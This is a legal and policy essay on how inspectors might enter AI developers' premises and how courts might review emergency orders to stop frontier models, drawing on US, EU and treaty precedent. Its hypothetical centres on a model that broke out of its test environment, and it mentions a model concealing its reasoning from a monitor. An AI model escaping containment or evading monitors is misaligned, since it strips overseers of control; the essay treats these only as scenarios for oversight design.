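The easiest safeguard would be to send the reports to more people. The July bill sends an IVO's findings to the Under Secretary and the developer, and lets state attorneys general request them. Congress could add its own committees and the GAO, with secure handling for anything secret. The president could still dismiss an Under Secretary for acting on a damaging report, but members of both parties in Congress would already have read it.

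## When may inspectors enter, copy data and question staff?

An inspector can report only what she has seen, and a developer may refuse to show her anything. Suppose a developer rents a hall in a Virginia data centre whose owner also rents space to a bank and a group of hospitals. A federal AI inspectorate hears that the developer never reported that one of its models broke out of its test environment. An inspector arrives and asks for the training logs, a copy of the model's weights, interviews with two engineers, and the stored conversations of everyone who used the model that week.

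### Whose interests each request affects

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches, protects company premises and papers as well as homes, but it protects business records, such as these logs, less than most things. If the inspectorate issued a subpoena (a written demand) for the logs instead of sending an inspector, a court would usually enforce it, provided the agency had authority to investigate, the demand was specific and the logs were relevant.

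The weights are a trade secret, and a copy of them is far more dangerous than a copy of the logs. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter fits on a portable drive. A thief who took the drive would have the model without having paid to train it, and could use it outside the developer's monitoring.

Under the Fifth Amendment, the engineers may refuse to answer questions if the answers could incriminate them, but the company has no such right. A power to enter a building also doesn't oblige the people inside to talk. The engineers may need protection from their employer too, because an engineer who knows about the escape is unlikely to describe it with the company's lawyer beside her.

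The users who wrote the conversations aren't present to object. Some will have asked about an illness, a divorce or a debt, and few of their messages will concern the escape.

The building owner's cooperation doesn't settle these matters. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that a landlord could not consent to a police search of a tenant's house. The same reasoning suggests that the owner may let inspectors into the lobby but not into the developer's hall. The bank and the hospitals also need protection, because their data are in the same building.

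### Warrants for inspections

In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), a San Francisco tenant had repeatedly refused to let housing inspectors into his home without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that he could insist on one, but it also made the warrant easier to get. The city could rely on reasonable standards for inspecting a whole area, such as the age of the buildings or the time since the last visit, without evidence of a fault in his flat.

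The Court applied the same approach to workplaces in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). A federal safety inspector had tried to enter an Idaho plumbing and electrical business that the agency had selected without any complaint against it. The owner turned him away, and the Court agreed that the inspector needed a warrant. A judge could issue one based on specific evidence of a violation or on a neutral plan for choosing which businesses to visit.

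The AI inspectorate could therefore get a warrant in two ways. It could show a judge the tip about the escape, or it could publish a plan to visit every site above a certain computing capacity once a year and show that this site was due. A judge would still protect the developer by checking that the inspector had not chosen it out of spite.

An agency cannot use this easier warrant for every purpose. In May 2025 a federal court in Texas refused to issue one for an immigration raid on a workplace, because the government needed the stronger evidence that a criminal search requires, according to Inside Privacy's *US District Court for the Southern District of Texas Denies Use of Administrative Inspection Warrant*. Officials need no warrant in an emergency, so they could enter the data centre to stop the model if it were attacking a hospital's network. But the Supreme Court held in a 1978 case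 about a burned furniture shop that investigators needed a warrant to return once the emergency and the immediate search for its cause were over.

### Is AI development a closely regulated industry?

Officials can inspect some businesses without a warrant because the owners chose a trade that the government supervises closely. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court put a junkyard that dismantled cars in this category, a classification that LibreTexts' *Administrative Searches* describes as somewhat implausible. The Court set three conditions for such inspections. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, and warrantless inspections must be necessary to serve that interest. The law must also provide an adequate substitute for a warrant by giving owners notice that inspections will happen and limiting the time, place and scope of those inspections.

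The Court has since kept the category of closely regulated industries small. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it considered a city ordinance that required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand. A hotelier who refused risked six months in jail. The Court held that hoteliers must have a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before they face that penalty. According to Justia's *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases*, the Court declined to treat hotels as closely regulated and noted that it had recognised only four such industries in 45 years: alcohol, firearms, mining and junkyards. Officers who suspect tampering can seize the register during the review, so objecting need not give a hotelier time to destroy evidence.

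The case for treating AI development as a closely regulated industry starts with its danger. The Court observed in *Patel* that running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to the public, and a company whose model has broken into other people's computers cannot easily claim the same. AI's novelty does not defeat the argument. In a 1981 case on mine inspections, the Court said it would be absurd to judge an industry only by how long the state had regulated it, because new and dangerous industries such as nuclear power could then never qualify. Lower courts have also applied the category fairly broadly. In *Phillip Killgore v. City of South El Monte* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that California's massage businesses were closely regulated.

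The argument against treating AI developers as closely regulated is that hardly any regulation of them exists yet. Courts consider an industry's history of warrantless inspections, how extensive its rules are, and whether other jurisdictions have similar rules, according to the Animal Legal & Historical Center's account of a challenge to Kansas's kennel inspections. American AI developers have no history of warrantless inspections, and the state laws that apply to them mostly require disclosure. The Tenth Circuit (2024) sent the Kansas case back to a lower court to decide whether the business was closely regulated and, if so, whether the searches were reasonable. The owners had objected to, among other things, a rule requiring them to open their premises within 30 minutes of an inspector's arrival.

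Even if a court accepted that AI development is a "closely regulated" industry, warrantless inspections might fail *Burger*'s necessity test. The inspectorate's best argument would be that a developer could delete logs in seconds. But a judge can issue a warrant without telling the developer, so inspectors could still arrive unannounced with one. For now, the argument against exempting these inspections from the warrant requirement is stronger, but it would weaken if Congress licensed frontier developers and regulated their work in detail.

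Courts could treat continuous monitoring differently. In November 2025 the First Circuit upheld a Maine rule requiring lobster boats with federal permits to carry satellite trackers that run whenever the boat is in the water. Casemine's *Thompson v. Wilson* explains that the court applied *Burger* and found the tracking reasonable. AP's *Supreme Court declines to hear the case of a lobster fisherman* reports that the Court turned down the lobsterman's appeal on 5 October 2026, which does not mean it endorsed the First Circuit's decision. A rule requiring AI chips to report how long they run would look similar. But the lobstermen worked in a trade with a long history of regulation and held federal permits, which AI developers do not have.

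Hiring private inspectors would not necessarily avoid these limits. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the FRONTIER Act's IVOs could see unredacted records "at any time". In 1989 the Supreme Court held that drug tests by private railway companies counted as government searches, because federal rules required some of the tests and strongly encouraged the rest. If a statute required IVOs to examine records, those examinations might count as government searches too.

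### Trade secrets and other people's data

A warrant for a model's weights would not settle what the inspectorate may do with them afterwards. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the chemical company Monsanto objected when the Environmental Protection Agency used and disclosed data that the company had submitted to get its pesticides approved. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, so the government may owe compensation when it destroys their value. Monsanto's claim depended on what the law promised when the company submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the statute guaranteed confidentiality, and breaking that guarantee would count as taking the company's property. Monsanto had no claim over data it submitted after Congress changed the law, because it knew what the agency might do with the data.

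An inspector who studied the weights and kept them secret would probably not be taking the developer's property, but an agency that passed them to a rival might owe the developer billions of dollars. Congress could reduce that risk by stating in advance who may see the weights and why, though this would help less with models that companies trained before the law existed. Monsanto also received permission to sell a pesticide in return for its data, so a developer that opened its systems only to avoid a fine would have a stronger complaint.

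The conversations raise the question of whether users lose their privacy by giving information to a company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police had carried out a search when they obtained several days of a suspect's phone location records from his network. On 29 June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, a bank robbery case, it extended the rule to a few hours of location data that Google held. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not surrender their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. The majority rejected the government's argument that the suspect had given up his claim to privacy by sharing the data with Google, according to Paul Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*.

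Neither case involved a chatbot or a safety inspector. Still, a week of conversations can reveal more about someone than two hours of movements, and the users in the example have done nothing suspicious. *Curing Administrative Search Decay* (Hans, 2018) described a similar problem when cities began demanding data from Uber and Airbnb: regulators were using a doctrine meant for inspecting businesses to collect information about the people who used them. In 2019 a federal judge blocked a New York ordinance that would have made home-sharing platforms hand over data on all their hosts every month. The judge found that the ordinance probably violated the platforms' own Fourth Amendment rights. The inspectorate would be on safer legal ground if it asked only for the conversations that led to the escape.

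### What the European Commission can demand

If the data centre were in Ireland, the inspectorate would be the European Commission's AI Office, with more power over the model than over the building. The Commission can demand the logs under Article 91 of the AI Act, as information it needs to check compliance, and can examine the weights under Article 92. It must give reasons for its request, and its own rules require the access to suit the purpose of the evaluation. Article 93 lets it order the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. Article 94 gives the developer procedural rights, including a hearing before most such measures unless the matter is urgent.

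None of these four articles lets officials enter the hall or question the engineers. In competition cases, the Commission's officials can enter a company suspected of fixing prices unannounced, copy its files, seal its offices and ask staff to explain documents. They can also search a director's home if a court approves. In an Article 92 request, by contrast, the Commission tells the developer what it wants and sets a deadline, so a dishonest developer has time to prepare.

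Since August, the AI Office has had similar powers of entry for AI systems, such as chatbots, if the same company makes both the system and the model inside it. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compared these powers to those in competition law while governments were still negotiating the text. The final version (Council of the EU, 2026) lets officials enter the operator's business premises in the EU, copy data, seal rooms and records, and ask staff for explanations. If anyone obstructs the officials, national authorities must help them, calling the police where appropriate.

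A developer could therefore refuse entry to inspectors investigating its model, but not to inspectors investigating the chatbot it had built on that model. This distinction is hard to defend, because the evidence of an escape may be on the same machines. The power covers the premises "of the operator concerned", so a developer might also argue that a rented hall is exempt because it belongs to someone else. That argument would probably fail, because the EU's general product-safety rules, which the article incorporates, cover any premises a company uses for its business. Inspectors would still be unable to reach the servers in Virginia.

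Some EU countries require a judge's permission for such an entry. The judge can check that the use of force is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but cannot decide whether the inspection is necessary or demand the AI Office's file. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can rule on whether the decision to inspect was lawful. These limits stop a national judge from blocking an EU investigation, but they also make the judge's approval a weaker safeguard than an American warrant, because the judge may have to rely on the AI Office's summary of its evidence.

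The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds every EU country, sets a minimum standard. In *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights held that the right to respect for the home can protect a company's offices, and found that French officials had violated that right by seizing documents without a judge's permission. In later judgments, it has accepted inspections without prior permission if a court can review them thoroughly afterwards.

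*Bernh Larsen Holding v. Norway* (2013) is closer to the example. Tax officials demanded a copy of everything on a server that three companies shared, because the companies had not separated their files. The Court allowed it. The officials had given notice, sealed the copy while the companies appealed, and had to destroy it when they finished. On that reasoning, an inspector could copy a mixed server if nobody could separate the data first, but could not justify copying the hospitals' records if they were on separate machines.

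### The first uses of the European powers

The Commission has so far relied on requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, which dates the first requests to 29 August rather than 24 August, describes two sets. In one, the Commission asked developers, including makers of some of the most advanced models, about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. In the other, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data, because they had published no summary of that data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

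By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, but Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) says the replies concerned safety and security. Outsiders cannot resolve the difference because the Commission has not named the companies. It could publish the questions and the number of recipients while keeping the companies' answers confidential.

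The AI Office's title for its letters, "Simple request for information", is misleading. A company need not answer a "simple request" under the new rules for AI systems, but it can be fined for ignoring a request about a general-purpose model.

None of these accounts describes an Article 92 evaluation, but the Commission is preparing for such evaluations by building secure environments where it can test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Mätzler adds that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing and opened a channel for whistleblowers. Officials have no power to question a developer's staff about a model, so they depend on employees who come forward.

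### Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

An inspection abroad needs the consent of a government as well as a company. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, member states give that consent in advance. Any member state that suspects a breach can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, and that state cannot refuse.

The accusing state sends its request and evidence to the director-general and the 41-member Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, by a three-quarters majority, if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty. The director-general must tell the inspected state which site the team will visit at least 12 hours before the team arrives in the country.

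Once the team arrives, the two sides negotiate a boundary around the site. Within 12 hours the host government must start recording every vehicle that leaves. It must let the inspectors inside within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. They may then stay for up to 84 hours, or longer if both sides agree. Their report goes to the council, which decides whether the state broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused the procedure.

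During the visit, the host can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, an arrangement known as managed access. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, limit chemical tests to whether listed substances are present, or restrict inspectors to a sample of rooms that they choose. If the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion another way.

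An AI treaty could not simply copy these rules. Nerve agents leave traces on pipes and soil, whereas a developer with 108 hours' warning could move its model weights to another country and wipe the machines. Guards watching the gates would not notice data leaving through a cable. Logging off the computers would hide what the inspectors had come to see. Managed access could instead let inspectors choose the tests, run them on the developer's machines and take away only the results.

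The procedure is also unproven, because no state had used it by 2025. Governments may have feared revealing their intelligence sources, provoking an inspection in return or accusing someone wrongly. The procedure may still deter cheating, but it gives little evidence that managed access works when the host has something to hide.

If the owner of an American site refuses consent, the US government needs a warrant to let inspectors in. An administrative warrant is enough for a routine inspection of a declared chemical plant. For a challenge inspection, the government must get a criminal search warrant, with probable cause and a precise description of the place, under a condition the Senate attached when it approved the chemical weapons treaty. A foreign government's suspicion might not persuade a judge. The treaty allows for this, since it requires each state to give only the greatest access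 its constitution permits. Congress went further in 1998, when it let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. The treaty contains no such exception, and a government that had broken an AI agreement could use one to keep inspectors out.

### Rules for an AI inspection

The inspectorate in Virginia could give notice and still protect the evidence if an order to preserve the logs and weights took effect at once and the developer then had a few days to contest handing them over. Developers could also deposit a digital fingerprint of their logs each day, which would show whether anyone had later altered the logs without revealing their contents. A judge could approve an unannounced entry if the inspectorate had reason to think the developer would destroy evidence despite the order.

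The warrant should name the training run, the dates and the machines, and exclude the machines used by the bank and the hospitals. For a routine visit, the judge would only need to confirm that the inspectorate had followed its published plan. She should require specific evidence before allowing an unplanned search or the copying of weights. A judge with a security clearance, on call at night, could decide within hours. The delay would be worth accepting, because without this check the agency could search any developer whose products displeased the government.

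The engineers should be able to speak to the inspector in private, with their own lawyers if they want them, and the law should void any employment contract that forbids it. The weights should normally stay where they are, because every copy is another target for thieves, and a government site that held every company's weights would be the most valuable target. If the inspectorate has to test the weights on its own machines, it should record who has access, delete the copy afterwards and compensate the developer for any leak.

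The hardest rule to write is what officials may later do with what they find. Under the EU text, the AI Office may use information from its inspections of AI systems only to enforce the AI Act. The American law on chemical inspections bars staff of the environmental and workplace-safety agencies from accompanying the international team, so that a treaty visit does not become a search for unrelated violations. An AI law could likewise bar the inspectorate from giving user conversations to the police, tax officials or immigration officers. An absolute ban would prevent inspectors from reporting a message in which someone plans a murder, so the law could allow an exception for imminent threats to life and require a criminal warrant for everything else.

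## How should courts review an order to stop or restrict a model?

If the inspectors in Virginia conclude the model is likely to break out again, the government may order the developer to switch it off, but the developer may believe the inspectors misread the logs. A judge could hear the developer's objection before the order takes effect, afterwards, or not at all, and could examine the evidence closely or largely accept the government's word. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, shows how much the timing and depth of review matter.

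### The timetable in section 8

Under the US House of Representatives bill, the Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary starts with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination and no technical assessment. He must first warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless he explains in writing why there is no time to do so because of the danger. To extend the restrictions, he needs a final order with a written finding of the facts and his main reasons.

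If he served a provisional order on 1 March 2027 and both sides used all the time available, the dates would be as follows.

| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 0 | The provisional order takes effect |
| 11 March | 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 10 April | 40 | Last day for the Secretary to hold the hearing and rule |
| 14 April | 44 | The Secretary issues a final order |
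| 15 April | 45 | The provisional order would have lapsed without a final order |
| 13 July | 134 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it |
| 11 October | 224 | The first renewal lapses unless he renews it again |

A developer could shorten this by requesting a hearing on the day it received the order. The Secretary would then have to rule by 31 March, and the provisional order would lapse seven days after his ruling unless he issued a final one. If he had not ruled by 15 April, he could not issue a final order. He could serve another provisional order only if the facts were materially different.

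The bill does not limit the number of renewals, but each one needs a new finding based on the facts at the time. The Secretary must lift an order once the developer meets the conditions stated in it or the danger has passed, and he has 14 days to answer a request to lift it.

At the hearing, the Secretary has the burden of proving that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define that phrase, but federal procurement rules use it for the evidence an official needs to suspend a contractor, and define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief. That is a lower standard than "more likely than not". The Secretary also makes the ruling and chooses who runs the hearing, so the developer has to persuade the official who issued the order that he made a mistake.

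The bill makes the Secretary's task even easier by defining an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. A risk can be present today even if the disaster would not happen for five years, so a Secretary could argue that any model with a foreseeable and material chance of helping to kill more than 50 people already poses an imminent risk. Congress could prevent this by requiring evidence that the harm itself may happen soon.

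### When a judge first sees the order

Ordinary judicial review begins only after a final order, and only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. That court must set a schedule within ten days of the developer's lawsuit, but it has no deadline for ruling. The losing side then has 30 days to appeal to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. Using one trial court avoids conflicting rulings and lets its judges gain experience with AI. It also means no other trial court can take a different view if this one gets the law wrong.

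The order stays in force while the case continues. A judge deciding whether to pause a government action usually considers whether the company challenging it is likely to win, whether waiting would cause the company irreparable harm, and what the public interest requires. Section 8, however, lets the court suspend a final order only if it determines that the order is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". Read literally, Section 8 requires a developer to win its case before it can get temporary relief.

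A provisional order that lapses without a final order appears to escape ordinary review. The bill bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one, and he may never do so. A developer that earned $10 million a day from the model would lose $450 million over 45 days, and no court could decide under ordinary law whether the Secretary had adequate evidence. American courts sometimes rule on short-lived orders that have expired, because officials could otherwise repeat them without facing a judge. But the bill would take away the jurisdiction courts need to do this.

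The public might not hear about a provisional order either, because the Secretary has to publish final orders but not provisional ones. He must send Congress a copy of both within three days. A developer that defied a provisional order in the hope of forcing a test case would risk a penalty of $10 million a day, and executives who wilfully violated the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

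The bill makes an exception for claims that section 8, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. A developer could therefore argue immediately that Congress had given the Secretary too much power. But it might not be able to argue that the Secretary had used a valid power to punish it for criticising the president, because that complaint is about his motive rather than the law. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring constitutional claims, and said that Congress must be clear if it wants to keep such claims out of court. A judge might read section 8 the same way, but much of the 45 days could pass before she decided.

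Congress could close this gap by letting the district court review a provisional order within a week and decide whether the order was lawful, even if it has already lapsed.

Representative Trahan's November revision is not known to change any of this. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she had not released the full text by 29 November. The changes that Lau and colleagues describe do not concern emergency orders.

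### Before the order takes effect, or after?

The Supreme Court's usual test for when a hearing must take place comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits without first giving him a hearing. The Court weighed his interest in the money, the risk of a mistake and how much an earlier hearing would reduce that risk, and the government's interest in avoiding the cost. The Court decided a later hearing was enough, partly because Eldridge would receive back pay if he won.

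When a model may be about to cause a disaster, the government's interest in acting before a hearing is much stronger than it was in *Eldridge*. If the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of causing a disaster that kills 5,000 people, waiting ten days for a hearing would result in about 50 expected deaths. But the developer also has a stronger argument than Eldridge did, because tests of AI models are less reliable than the medical reports in his case, and section 8 offers no compensation for revenue lost under a mistaken order.

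Prompt review after the order takes effect would help both sides. If a judge heard the case on day 5 and lifted a mistaken order that day, the developer would lose $50 million instead of $450 million. The order would stay in force until then, so the public would face extra danger only if the judge wrongly lifted it.

The Supreme Court has allowed longer waits. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), it upheld a law under which a suspended bank official could wait up to 90 days for a decision. But a grand jury had already charged the official with a crime, so people outside the agency had looked at the evidence. An IVO's warning that a model posed an imminent danger could serve the same purpose, but section 8 does not require one.

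The government's best precedent for restricting review is *Yakus v. United States* (1944). In 1942 Congress let an official set maximum wartime prices and sent all challenges to a special court, which could not suspend a price while it considered the case. Albert Yakus, a Boston meat dealer, sold beef above the limit and tried to argue at his criminal trial that the limit was unlawful. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he could not, because he had failed to use the special court.

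Section 8 similarly sends challenges to one court and bars a developer from disputing a final order's validity when the government sues to enforce it. But Yakus could have gone to the special court, while a developer whose provisional order lapsed would have had no ordinary way to challenge it in any court. Justice Wiley Rutledge dissented, arguing that Congress should not make judges enforce a rule while forbidding them to ask whether it is valid. His objection applies more strongly to section 8's provisional orders than to the wartime price limits.

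### How far should judges defer on uncertain science?

A judge applying the "arbitrary and capricious" standard asks whether the official considered the relevant evidence and gave a reasonable explanation, not whether she would have made the same decision herself. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), environmental groups challenged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption that permanently stored nuclear waste would release no radiation. Nobody could be sure of that over thousands of years. The Supreme Court upheld the assumption and said that courts should generally be "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science.

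Deference has limits, however. Less than three weeks later, the same justices rejected the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in cars. The highway safety agency had not explained why it didn't require airbags instead.

A court can reasonably defer to a prediction only if the person who made it had the relevant expertise. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission made its assumption after public hearings and with a large technical staff. Section 8 gives the final decision to the Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee who must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but can overrule her. Even for a final order, he needs a technical assessment only if he has published testing methods that bear on the danger, so he could avoid the requirement by publishing none. A court could reasonably defer to a careful technical assessment and look much harder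 at an order that contradicted or lacked one.

Judges no longer defer to agencies on what a law means. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 decision that had required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. A judge would therefore decide whether a risk must threaten harm soon to count as "present", but would still defer to the Secretary on how dangerous the model was.

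It can be hard to separate the law from the facts. Under the bill, a catastrophic risk can arise from a model "evading control" of its developer. If the Secretary found that a model was evading control by concealing its reasoning from a monitor, he would be both describing its behaviour and interpreting the statute.

Deference also makes a poor prediction hard to expose. If the Secretary stops a harmless model, no disaster follows, and he can claim that his order prevented one. The judge may never learn which of the department's predictions were wrong, so she cannot easily tell whether it deserves her trust.

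### Evidence that the developer cannot see

Section 8 requires the Secretary to give the developer all the information he relied on, and makes no exception for classified evidence. If American intelligence had intercepted messages from a group planning an attack with the model, the Secretary might have to reveal the interception or justify the order without it. The bill also has no rules for how a court should handle secret evidence.

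American judges often read classified evidence without showing it to the other side. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit ruled two years later that Ralls should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it, but that the government could withhold the classified part. A closed hearing protects intelligence sources. Its main failing is that the judge hears only the government's interpretation, a long-standing criticism of the US surveillance court.

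Britain uses special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see secret evidence and argue on behalf of the person who is not allowed to see it. Once an advocate has read the evidence, she generally cannot discuss it with that person. If the evidence were a log that appeared to show a model copying itself, she could not ask the engineer who built the logging system whether the log showed a routine backup. In *A. and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that people detained without trial must know enough about the allegations to give their advocate useful instructions. Telling a developer only that its model was dangerous would not meet that standard.

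A federal court can also appoint its own expert, who could tell the judge whether a test supports the government's conclusion. But few people who haven't worked for a developer or the government understand the newest models, so a neutral expert may be hard to find. A judge who cannot follow the technical dispute may adopt the expert's opinion as her ruling, which would be another case of the expert/boss fallacy.

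Most disputes about models may not need these arrangements, because much of the evidence will come from the developer's own computers. Some developers already do classified work. Anthropic was the first frontier company to deploy models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. A judge could let a few of the developer's lawyers and engineers who have security clearance read the file, with penalties for leaking it. This would work less well if the secret were the government's test, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass.

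### European review of orders and fines

A developer can challenge a binding European Commission order immediately, even if the order is temporary. The developer has two months to ask the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts in Luxembourg, to annul the order. Either side can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

As under section 8, suing does not suspend the order. The General Court's president can suspend it if the developer has a plausible case, faces serious and irreparable damage, and has more at stake than the public. Lost revenue rarely counts as irreparable unless it threatens the company's survival, so a rich developer would usually have to obey the order until the court ruled.

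Courts can take years to rule on a ban. In December 1998 EU governments banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic in animal feed, because they feared it would make bacteria that infect humans resistant to treatment. Pfizer, the manufacturer, sued and asked the court to suspend the ban, but the court's president refused. In September 2002 the court upheld the ban, although the EU's own scientific committee had found the evidence too weak to justify it. The court held that governments may act before the science is settled and may depart from scientific advice, but they must assess the risk scientifically, give reasons, and not act on a purely hypothetical danger.

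European judges usually overturn a complex technical assessment only for a manifest error. Since a 2005 decision on the packaging company Tetra Laval, they must also check that the European Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, and that it supports the conclusion. This gives a developer more specific grounds for challenging an order than the general requirement of a reasonable explanation in *Baltimore Gas*, but judges still don't replace the Commission's technical judgement with their own.

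The EU's courts have much more freedom when reviewing fines than when reviewing orders to restrict a model. The AI Act gives them "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines on makers of general-purpose models, so judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine themselves. A developer that the Commission fined 3 per cent of its turnover could therefore get a fuller review than one that had to withdraw its main model, even if the withdrawal cost far more.

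### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In 2026 two American courts had to decide how far to trust a national-security decision about the AI company Anthropic. The case concerned government purchases, so Anthropic could still sell its model Claude to other customers.

Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude, except for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses", and it refused. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth formally determined on 3 March that Claude presented a significant supply-chain risk. Anthropic received notice the next day, and on 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. The Pentagon also barred contractors from using them in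 Pentagon work.

Hegseth had used two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in Northern California, set aside the designation made under a Pentagon procurement law. National Law Review reports that this law covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and that Lin ruled it did not cover a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith. She also found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

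On 25 September the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for a two-to-one majority, held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, regardless of Anthropic's motive.

The majority also found "ample support" for the Pentagon's fear that Claude might fail during a military operation, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. It rejected Anthropic's due process claim because the Pentagon had promptly told the company its reasons and let it contest the decision. It also rejected the free-speech claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not Anthropic's advocacy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented,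 arguing that Congress had in mind threats such as foreign sabotage and that the ruling would let the Secretary threaten to apply the same label to any contractor who refused his demands.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling. Its petition argues that Hegseth bypassed the notice and response that the law requires before a designation, and that the majority excused this because those steps would not have changed his decision. If that describes the ruling correctly, it is a worrying precedent for section 8, because an official who has already made up his mind can always say a hearing would have made no difference.

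The government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). On 20 November, Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Three cases are a small basis for a prediction, and the full court had not announced a decision by that date. Meanwhile, the Pentagon may continue to exclude Claude under the 2018 Act.

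The two courts disagreed largely because one statute refers to "an adversary" and the other to "any person". A precise definition of imminent risk might therefore help a developer facing an emergency order more than a slightly less deferential standard of review would.

The case also exposes a weakness in section 8's ban on using other federal powers. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue immediately over any other restriction imposed wholly or substantially for that reason. But the Pentagon excluded Claude because the model might refuse military tasks, so the ban would not have applied.

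Officials could also restrict a model through trade law. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Trump administration had recently lifted export controls on two other Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An official who wanted to avoid section 8's deadlines could impose similar controls and cite competition with China instead of catastrophic risk. A judge would then have to determine the real reason, even though the government would hold most of the evidence.

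### Are courts too slow and inexpert?

The Anthropic case supports the complaint that courts are slow. The Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Claude passed on 2 September, more than three weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled. Under section 8, a Secretary could renew a final order twice in the time that case took, and the developer might have to bring a new challenge each time because each renewal would rest on a new finding.

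Courts can act faster when they treat a case as urgent. In 1952 a federal judge blocked President Truman's seizure of the steel mills three weeks after it began, and the Supreme Court upheld that ruling on 2 June, less than two months after the seizure. In 1971 the Supreme Court ended a temporary ban on the New York Times publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, 15 days after the ban began. But both cases mainly raised questions of law, and a factual dispute about what a model can do would probably take longer.

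Judges also lack the skill to evaluate a model themselves, but they can spot some mistakes without it. A judge can notice if the government tested an earlier version of the model, ignored the Under Secretary's objections or left out results that favoured the developer. She is less likely to notice a subtle flaw in the test, which is the best reason to give her an independent expert.

Unreviewed power is more dangerous because officials can conceal their mistakes. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court accepted the army's claim that military necessity justified removing Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Government lawyers knew that other agencies had contradicted parts of the army's account but did not tell the Court. A federal judge overturned Fred Korematsu's conviction in 1983 after researchers found documents showing this. Judicial review had failed because the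 judges deferred to the army without seeing the contrary evidence. An AI law should therefore require the government to give the court all relevant material, including what the Secretary chose not to rely on.

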